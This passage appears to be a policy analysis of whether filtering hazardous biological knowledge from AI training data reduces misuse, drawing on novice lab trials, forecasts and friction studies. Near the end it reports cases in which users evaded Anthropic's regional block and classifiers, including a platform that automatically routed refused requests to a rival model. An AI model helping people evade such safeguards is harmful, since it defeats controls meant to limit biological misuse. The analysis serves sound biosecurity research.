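Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article from SecureBio, use an existing division of tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, or has written down where few people will find it. A technician may know, for example, which step of a published method beginners always get wrong.
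- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. In some laboratories one person prepares the samples and another runs the instrument, and neither could do the whole job.

A model should be most useful for the weak kind. If the technician's warning is in an old forum post, the model may have learned it in training and be able to repeat it when a beginner reaches that step. It can't give the beginner a steady hand, although it can offer advice on what to practise. It might replace a missing colleague's advice, but somebody still has to do the colleague's work.

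### Does lack of skill hold back weapons programmes?

In a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic case that documents leave out practical skill. They interviewed weapons designers and argued that much of the designers' judgment passed from person to person instead of through documents. If a generation of designers retired without training replacements, later designers would have to reinvent part of the technology.

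Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which examines state programmes and the Aum Shinrikyo cult. She argues that money, scientists and documents were not enough, because skills moved slowly between sites, and secrecy and poor management kept people from sharing what they knew.

Jia and her co-authors, with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, reply that this literature treats easy and hard skills as a single barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to follow a full procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

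American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these people had teachers and working equipment, so the figures are weaker evidence about somebody working alone and in secret. Much of the argument depends on the claim that basic skills are enough, which a public article can hardly demonstrate in detail.

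The two sides are also partly discussing different tasks. State programmes wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and deliver reliably, which is much harder than producing a small amount of something dangerous once. Expert judgment could be essential for a state programme but unnecessary for producing a small amount once.

### What each answer would mean for filtering

If practical skill is the main barrier and a model can't supply it, an attacker gains little from either a model or a handbook. In that case, the difference between the two is small and filtering adds little protection. The critic of filtering is then right, but the reason is that information isn't what holds attackers back (1a3orn's Blocker Principle), not that the handbook is a good replacement for the model.

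If a model can coach a beginner through mistakes, premise 4 looks much weaker, since no handbook can do that. But an attacker without access to an unfiltered model could still use a filtered one, which may also be a good coach. Growing cells and joining pieces of DNA are routine in medical research, and a narrow hazard filter would probably leave most text about them in the training data. The filter would mainly affect advice specific to dangerous agents. To remove coaching in general, a developer would have to discard a great deal of ordinary biology, and Jerry Wei of Anthropic gave that loss as a reason not to rely on filtering.

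If basic skill is easy to learn elsewhere, as SecureBio argues, a model adds less by teaching it, but the information a filter removes matters more because more people could act on it. Suppose filtering lowers an attacker's chance of getting a workable plan from 60% to 40%. If attackers can carry out a workable plan 5% of the time, their overall success rate falls by one percentage point, from 3% to 2%. If they can carry it out 40% of the time, the rate falls by eight points, from 24% to 16%.

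Defenders probably need a model's coaching in practical skills less than attackers do, because a new technician in a hospital laboratory can ask a supervisor. A lone attacker has no supervisor, so a model that could replace one would help the attacker more. This difference favours filtering only where the filter weakens the coaching.

### The Active Site trial

In summer 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest test so far of whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.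 The other 76 had no access to models.

The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They couldn't ask anyone for technical help, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks used low-risk materials and represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them counted as the core series of tasks. The scientists judging the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

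The success rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
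| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people with only the internet completed the core sequence, compared with four people with models. Chance could easily produce that difference (P = 0.759). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

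The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Both P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. This makes the evidence weaker than the same P values from a single two-sided test would be.

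After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a moderate decrease and a large increase, but the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. People with access to AI models also got further through the tasks. They had a higher completion rate than people without access on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

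So the trial is fairly good evidence that those models did not greatly improve beginners' success, though it does not rule out a smaller effect. For the core sequence, the 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. If people with a filtered model would do at least as well as people with only the internet, filtering those models could have prevented at most about seven successes per hundred beginners. That would still have mattered, because seven more successes per hundred would have doubled the internet-only group's success rate.

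The possible benefit in cell culture was larger, but a hazard filter would probably not have removed most of it, because scientists grow human cells to study cancer and test drugs, and ordinary textbooks describe the methods.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment, so a public source may be at least as good as a model for teaching some hands-on skills. This supports premise 4 where supporters of filtering might expect it to fail. However, the ranking reflects participants' opinions, and those who valued AI help would have split their votes among several models. People with models also used them more than any single website.

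Participants with access to the models seem to have been disappointed by them. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models helped, while participants without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Heavier users were not detectably more successful at cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, so more practised users might have gained more.

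The design also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. Anyone who completed all three core tasks had shown useful skills but had not made a dangerous virus, and might not have been able to make one.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many readers took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects the public, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) questioned that interpretation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on the DNA assembly task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. This step required only analysis, so a good model should have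 been able to help.

Choosing the right materials looked easy in the original records. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and 56 of those seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed in the laboratory.

The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used a correct combination, and four of those used an unsuitable method, so 29 could have succeeded. Of the 44 apparent laboratory failures, 27 had therefore started from a choice that could not work.

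If we count only people with a workable choice, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%) instead of 12 of 56 (21%). In the earlier illustration, where filtering lowers the chance of a workable plan by 20 percentage points, this would roughly double the filter's effect, from about four points to about eight. Some of the failures would also be due to the models of mid-2025, which often gave incorrect advice on this task, rather than to participants' poor lab technique. Better models could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's technique.

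The reanalysis can't show how many more people would have succeeded with good advice. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful than the rest, and some of the others would have made mistakes in the laboratory anyway. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the practical stage could be "as high as" 41%. The participants' prompts may also be partly to blame, because the models of 2025 handled poorly written ones badly.

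These figures also don't measure uplift, because they cover only people who had models. In the internet-only group, 14 of 76 people completed the same task, slightly more than in the group with models. The bad advice helps explain why models gave no advantage, but we would need a new trial to learn how large the advantage would be without that advice.

The bad advice was about choosing pieces of DNA for a routine assembly, which is standard molecular biology. This matters for the marginal-benefit argument. A better model might help an attacker more with such a step, but a narrowly filtered version of that model would probably help nearly as much. The reanalysis weakens the claim that the need for practical skill makes models harmless, but it gives much less support to the claim that removing text about weapons would do so.

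### Smaller laboratory trials

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had already tried a similar experiment on a much smaller scale. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, which took about three days. All ten had the internet, and five of them also had OpenAI's o1 model.

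On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but it describes only one additional success, which implies a total of two.

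Experts helped people who were stuck, so even the first-attempt figures do not cleanly measure what a beginner can do alone. The researchers think small trials should focus on how people succeed or fail rather than on statistical significance.

In preliminary work, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have, and most volunteers found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. An experienced colleague at the bench would have avoided both problems.

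In a comparison of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues also list a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. A trial that small could miss even a large effect, so it adds little to the Active Site result.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

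| Median prediction for the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. Virologists overestimated beginners the most, expecting 30% to succeed with only the internet. With only 17 virologists, this may be partly chance, but people who have practised a skill for years may also forget how hard it was to learn. The same bias could affect SecureBio's scientists when they judge how quickly a beginner can learn laboratory work.

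Cell culture is a partial exception. Active Site's researchers expected it to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. This suggests that "tacit" skills vary considerably in difficulty, as SecureBio argues, and that experts are not especially good at predicting which ones will stop a beginner.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

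A fivefold advantage in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecasters' estimate of the danger. They evidently thought that factors such as motive and access to materials also limit attacks. Anyone who multiplies the harm from attacks by the change in laboratory success would therefore overstate how much a filter protects. But these are opinions about a very rare event, and the forecasters gave them before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure in DNA assembly began with a wrong choice.

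### Help with information and help with execution

Anterola and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the weak laboratory results with the fourfold improvement Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Information is the main barrier only in planning. The later stages depend mostly on practical skill, physical access or institutions that watch for suspicious activity.

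In their assessment, models already help so much with planning that scores on the standard tests have reached their ceiling. Help with designing biological agents is substantial and growing, but help with the whole sequence is low and uncertain. In Anthropic's own trials, using Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores for laboratory protocols by 1.82, and using Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. The company judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise.

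An attack has to succeed at every stage, so a large improvement in one stage may have little effect on the overall chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a good plan and a 1% chance of completing everything else. A perfect planning assistant would raise the overall chance from 0.5% to 1%. A filter that removed all of this help would lower it by half a percentage point, which could still matter a lot if a successful attack would kill a great many people.

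A hazard filter works mainly on the planning and design stages, where models currently help most. Its value therefore depends on how hard the practical stages are, which it doesn't affect. If those stages become easier, each good plan becomes more dangerous, and withholding the information needed to make it prevents more harm.

Anterola and colleagues think models are starting to supply this skill. They cite systems that connect AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work as it happens, and others that automate parts of experimental design. No one has shown that any of these systems can produce a weapon from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues conclude that practical barriers still hold but that nobody should treat them as permanent. A filtered model might operate the same robots, so automation makes the missing information more important without making the filter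 any better at withholding it.

Attackers with some training may benefit more from models than beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that this may be true of people with basic university-level biology, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that previous experience changed the benefit in cell culture, but nearly all of its participants were beginners, so it could hardly have tested this.

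### Newer models

The models in the Active Site trial are now well behind the best ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run of a DNA design task related to the step that participants got wrong. The researchers note that published literature describes the necessary methods well, which again suggests that a narrow filter would leave this ability largely intact.

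The UK's AI Security Institute reached more worrying conclusions than Active Site did. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using models are almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also found that beginners with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models are more helpful than experts with doctorates when an experiment goes wrong.

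The finding about troubleshooting is the most direct evidence that a model can supply weak tacit knowledge, because handbooks tend to omit the judgment needed to work out why an experiment failed. The fivefold figure concerns written procedures, so it is evidence about planning. Beginners' success with a model counts as uplift only if similar people fail without one, and more than half of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at cell culture.

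No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. Reflection AI ran a trial in which beginners had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. The company concluded that neither model gave beginners material help, but it acknowledged that the sample was small and included one outlier. Participants could use only their assigned model, so the trial does not show how either model compares with the internet. They also did no laboratory work. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

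The forecasters expect only modest progress in such trials. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated how well beginners would do the first time and may have overcorrected.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, explains in an article for METR, which evaluates AI models, why evidence arrives so slowly. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months, with developers strengthening their safeguards if the results are bad. He warns that this works only when a developer can reverse a release.

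A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and has to choose its pretraining filter before anyone can test how well the model coaches beginners. The developer has to rely on results from older models, and the ones in the Active Site trial gave bad advice that newer models no longer give.

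## Does making information less convenient stop people who want it?

The convenience reply to the marginal-benefit argument rejects premise 5, the claim that attackers who can't get the knowledge from the model will use the substitutes. Even a toxicology handbook that matched an unfiltered model in every respect would help only the people who opened it. If a poisoner asks a filtered model about a toxin, gets a vague answer and drops the idea, the filter has prevented an attack even though the information was in the library.

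Inconvenience can matter more than the quality of the substitutes. In the earlier example of 100 attempted attacks, most of the filter's benefit came from discouraging attackers.

Critics respond that inconvenience won't stop determined attackers. Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon is unlikely to abandon it because the reading takes an extra afternoon, so 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution disregards a little inconvenience. Researchers can't ethically give would-be poisoners a filtered model and watch what they do, so the evidence comes from people who wanted other things. Its value depends on how closely those people resemble someone planning an attack.

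### Censorship that anyone can get around

China's internet controls are the best-studied case of friction. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, distinguishes censorship that threatens punishment from censorship that works like a tax, which makes information take more time or money to get but leaves it available. Her main example of the tax is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country.

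Very few people in mainland China get around the firewall. In surveys, about 3–5% of urban residents reported using a VPN. The number of regular Twitter users who gave their location as mainland China was about the same as the number who gave Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, although the mainland had around 100 times as many people online. When people who knew that the firewall could be avoided were asked in surveys why they didn't avoid it, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too bothersome, and very few mentioned fear.

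The people who got around the firewall were richer, better educated and younger than those who didn't, and much more interested in politics. Roberts therefore calls the firewall a regressive tax. Like these people, someone planning an attack already wants the information, but he may lack their education and money.

Sudden blocks had a different effect. People who had grown used to a service noticed its loss and looked for a way back. When the Chinese government cut off Instagram in 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, total use from the mainland fell. But Roberts and a colleague believe that people also downloaded millions of VPNs, which they then used for Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

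Filters may have an advantage over refusals because they are harder to notice. Only half of the internet users in one survey of Chinese cities knew that the firewall existed, and Roberts thinks its low visibility helps explain why so few people try to evade it. A refusal alerts the user that there is something to find, whereas a filtered model may give a poor answer that a beginner could mistake for all there is to know. The advantage disappears if the user knows about the filter, and developers such as Moonshot announce theirs.

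Low use of VPNs might also mean that few people want the blocked content. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment that helps separate this explanation from inconvenience. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

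Only 55% of the students who received the subscription without further encouragement activated it, despite repeated reminders, while 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs within a week. Even among active users of the tool for bypassing censorship, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites. Removing most of the inconvenience had almost no effect on how much censored news the students read, so inconvenience alone can't have been keeping them away from it.

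The researchers also tried to raise demand in another group with free subscriptions. Newsletters about foreign news sites made little difference. The students then took four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* in Chinese. Among those who had activated the tool, reading on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew when the free subscription ran out. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated what they would learn from these sites.

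Both sides of the marginal-benefit argument can use this result. A critic of filtering can say that most of the students, unlike a poisoner looking for a toxin, never wanted the information. The students most like the poisoner would be those who had bought a bypass tool before the experiment began, who made up 22% at the more selective university and 3.4% at the other. But a beginner may also underestimate what a technical paper would add to a filtered model's answer, and not look for one for much the same reason that the students ignored foreign news. The experiment provides little evidence about somebody who needs a particular fact to carry out a plan, because the students lost nothing they cared about by staying ignorant.

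### The change in household gas

A stronger test would involve people with a powerful motive. British researchers found one in the history of the gas supply, which used to contain enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide over the 1960s and early 1970s, for reasons unrelated to preventing suicide.

Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. These figures imply that gas suicides fell by about 2,290 a year and suicides by other means rose by only about 270, or roughly one for every nine fewer gas deaths. Clarke and Mayhew regard this as the clearest demonstration that blocking an opportunity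 can prevent even deeply motivated acts without people simply turning to another method.

The total combines groups with different trends. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell in every group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell, but suicides by other methods generally rose, sharply in some groups. In certain groups, the rise seemed to offset the fall.

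Total suicides also seemed to fall less in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, attribute this to a simultaneous rise in other suicides that the change in gas did not cause. That may be right, but displacement is hard to tell from an unrelated trend. After a similar change to car exhausts in the 1990s, researchers cited in *Suicide/undetermined by gases* found a compensating rise in suicides by another method among young and middle-aged men.

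So other methods, though available to everyone, replaced only a small part of the suicides by gas, at least in England and Wales. This is the best evidence for the convenience reply, because the motive was as serious as any. But the resemblance to a planned attack is limited. A suicidal crisis can pass before the person finds another method, while somebody who has worked on a weapon for several months has already kept the same intention through many interruptions.

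### Offenders who plan

Criminologists have asked the same question about ordinary crime, usually by checking whether preventing burglaries or thefts in one place moves them to another. A review of 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting found signs of this displacement in 26% of the tests for it. In 27%, crime also fell in places or situations that the measure did not cover. When researchers interviewed burglars, fewer than half said they would look for another target after being thwarted. However, much of this crime is opportunistic, and a burglar who finds a window locked has spent only a few minutes on the house.

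Hijackers are closer to the attackers in this dispute, because many of them plan carefully. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected data on 1,101 attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed 828 in detail. They found that new attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at passenger checkpoints. Hijackers also became less likely to divert flights to Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime.

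Dugan and colleagues separated hijackers by motive and found that the measures significantly reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims, but not hijackings by terrorists. This is roughly what the critic would predict. The measures may still have had some effect on terrorists, but the result doesn't support the idea that obstacles deter the most committed people as much as everyone else.

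Some terrorists may have changed their methods after airports installed metal detectors. Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and other hostage-taking. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research, summarises a review of five studies that found a similar pattern. Airport security prevented about six hijackings per period, but other kinds of attack rose by about seven, and the combined change was not significant. All but one of the studies used data that ended in 1988.

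Later evidence is more encouraging. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether the security measures the United States adopted after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. They found no shift, and the measures seemed to benefit targets abroad too.

These studies mostly concern people who switch to a different attack. If a filter leads somebody to use a gun instead of a pathogen, the public is still safer, because a pathogen attack could be far worse than a shooting. The marginal-benefit argument only requires the attacker to keep the same plan and get the information from another page, which should be easier than learning a new method.

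Metal detectors also raise the chance of arrest, whereas a user who gets a vague answer from a model loses only time. Both differences suggest that a filter would deter determined attackers less than airport security, which did not clearly deter terrorists.

### Public but scattered

Before language models existed, governments had to decide what to do with hazardous information that was already public somewhere. Their decisions show different ways of reasoning about making such information less convenient to get, but they don't show whether doing so works.

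After the September 2001 attacks, the US government's mapping agencies asked RAND whether their public maps and data helped terrorists. RAND looked for information that was useful to an attacker and had no good alternative. According to Nextgov's *Rand* (2004), fewer than 1% of the 629 federal data sets (six at most) met both criteria. Much of the rest lacked the detail or timeliness an attack would require. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports more than 300 sources of similar data outside the federal government, including companies, universities and foreign organisations.

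RAND was in effect applying premises 3 and 4. If an equally good copy of a map was available elsewhere, removing the federal copy would achieve little. Withholding made sense for the few data sets that were useful and unique, and RAND's *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* notes that federal agencies had stopped publishing them. But checking whether alternatives exist doesn't show whether an attacker would take the trouble to look for one, or would find it. RAND did not rule out that somebody could exploit the data that remained public.

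A year before those attacks, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department had deliberately made some information about chemical plants less convenient to get. American law required plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to describe what an accidental release could do to the surrounding area. People living nearby had an obvious interest in these scenarios, but according to FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*, there was concern that publishing them would expose the plants to terrorism. In the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), Congress made the scenarios subject to special rules, which the EPA and the Justice Department issued in August 2000.

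The scenarios stayed public as paper copies, which the EPA says people can read in 55 reading rooms in federal buildings around the country. Visitors can't photocopy the documents or take them away, and they can see the scenarios for no more than ten plants, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*. The 1999 law also made companies hold a public meeting about their plans, so neighbours could learn about the local plant without going to a reading room.

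This arrangement mainly reduces the advantage attackers get from being free to choose a target, an effect that a simple count of substitutes would miss. A resident usually cares about one plant, while an attacker would like to compare hundreds and pick the worst. The rules make that comparison slow. They also require a visit in person, which somebody planning a crime may wish to avoid.

The Supreme Court made a related distinction in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. Most entries in such a record are already public in some courthouse or police station, so the journalists argued that he had little privacy left to protect. The Court disagreed and let the FBI withhold the record. It reasoned that a computerised summary in one place is very different from papers someone could find only by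 searching across the country. It called the protection that scattered records provide "practical obscurity".

An unfiltered language model is more like the FBI's summary than the courthouse files, and a filter restores some of the obscurity. The ruling doesn't settle whether inconvenience stops people, because the Court was interpreting a privacy exemption and didn't need to estimate how many people would search the files. The Court also assumed that a person would have to do the searching.

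Inconvenience is a weaker barrier than it used to be. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a criminal who used rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and scan them for login credentials that programmers had left inside. The apps were all public, but no human would have read them all. The company concludes that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet. Toxicology is harder to scan for than passwords, but a filtered model with a search tool can still check many sources in a minute. Filtering therefore adds less inconvenience as models do more of the searching.

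### What people have asked chatbots

Some attackers have already used chatbots for things they could have looked up. In January 2025, a soldier in the US Army's Special Forces set off an explosion in a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police reported that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition while planning it. OpenAI said the model had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Later that year, federal investigators reported that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had also asked an AI chat program about explosives.

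These men chose the chatbot over a search engine, which a supporter of filtering can cite as evidence that convenience mattered to them, but the choice doesn't show that they would have given up without the chatbot. To learn whether it made a difference, we would need to know what each man would have done after a useless answer, and the soldier's training suggests that he had other ways to find out. OpenAI's response also fails to show that the chatbot made no difference, because public information helps only people who find it.

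Anthropic's five cases of scientists who evaded its regional block are more informative, because some of them then ran into another obstacle and the company saw what they did next.

The most persistent group ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The operators had built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operators were back within days, and within weeks they were using new subscriptions under new identities. They later tested their software to make sure sensitive requests did not reach Claude by mistake.

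This is an example of premise 5. A substitute existed, and people who met an obstacle built an automatic route to it, so their customers didn't have to notice the refusal. Once somebody has done that work, everyone who uses the result faces almost no friction.

In a second, contrasting case, a researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the subject on its better models, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest ones. When Anthropic retired one weak model, the researcher moved to another. The company estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The classifiers didn't stop this motivated expert, who apparently settled for weaker models. But Anthropic could see only the activity on its own service, and the researcher may have used other companies'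 models as well.

In the remaining three cases, the users had little to get around apart from the regional block. In about an hour, one user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that the classifier was not designed to restrict. These cases don't show how a hazard filter might have affected the users, because nobody withheld the knowledge from them.

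The cases are also hard to interpret as evidence about attackers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, what the evasion meant. Koblentz said it could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or just scientists trying to get the best tools for their careers. Another expert thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe. If so, the evasion shows how far people will go for convenience but isn't particular evidence of malice.

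The sample also over-represents persistent users, because anyone who gave up at the regional block and went back to a textbook would never have appeared in Anthropic's records. Roberts's surveys suggest that such people could greatly outnumber the ones who got through. Anthropic's cases therefore show that some skilled users overcome friction, but not what share do.

### Who would give up?

Inconvenience is most likely to deter people whose interest is shallow or brief, and beginners who can't tell that an answer is incomplete. It should matter much less to a trained person with a settled plan, or to anyone whose employer or accomplices can find a workaround and share it. Casual attackers are probably far more numerous, so a filter could discourage most of the people who ask a model about a toxin. The number of people discouraged would still be a poor measure of protection, because those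 who give up most easily are often the least likely to succeed.

In the invented example below, 90 casual attackers each have a 1% chance of success and 10 determined ones each have a 30% chance. The substitutes are exactly as good as the unfiltered model, so the filter works only by making the information less convenient to get. It makes 80% of the casual attackers give up, but only 5% of the determined ones.

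| | Casual | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, unfiltered model | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attempts, filtered model | 18 | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| Successes, unfiltered model | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Successes, filtered model | 0.18 | 2.85 | 3.03 |

The filter prevents almost three-quarters of the attempts but less than a quarter of the successes, so judging it by the number of abandoned conversations would greatly overestimate its value.

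The result changes if casual attackers are more competent. If each has a 10% chance of success, friction reduces successes from 12 to 4.65, or by about 61%. Friction would therefore become more valuable if AI made beginners much more capable, provided that the friction still made them give up. But the same progress could also make substitutes easier to use, particularly if attackers can switch to another open-weight model.

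Defenders also give up when information is harder to get. Roberts cites a survey in which 71% of American companies operating in China reported that blocked websites hurt their business, and Chinese scientists have complained that the firewall disrupts their work. These people had the money, the education and a good reason to get around the firewall. If one clinician in ten doesn't open the handbook after a vague answer from a filtered model, a tenth of those questions go unanswered, however good the handbook is.

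The reading-room rules mainly burdened people who wanted to compare many plants, while a filter burdens everyone who asks about the subject. That includes clinicians with a patient waiting, who have less time to look elsewhere than someone planning a poisoning.

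## Which alternatives should count when other AI models supply the same knowledge?

A poisoner who gets a vague answer from a filtered model may ask another company's model, because that is easier than consulting a toxicology handbook. If the other model is unfiltered, open to everyone and about as capable, it is a nearly perfect substitute, and the marginal-benefit argument is stronger than it is for any book or search engine. But the other model can discuss toxins in detail only because its developer left text about them in the training data, while the handbook will be in the library whatever AI companies do. Whether rival models should count as substitutes therefore depends partly on whether one developer's decision not to filter can excuse another's.

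### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework to work out how much danger open-weight models add. An analyst who uses it takes six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse a model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
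4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the added risk, allowing for new defences and for the help that models give defenders.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the poisoner's case, the analyst would have to describe the handbook, the poisons centres and any controls on buying chemicals before estimating what a model adds.

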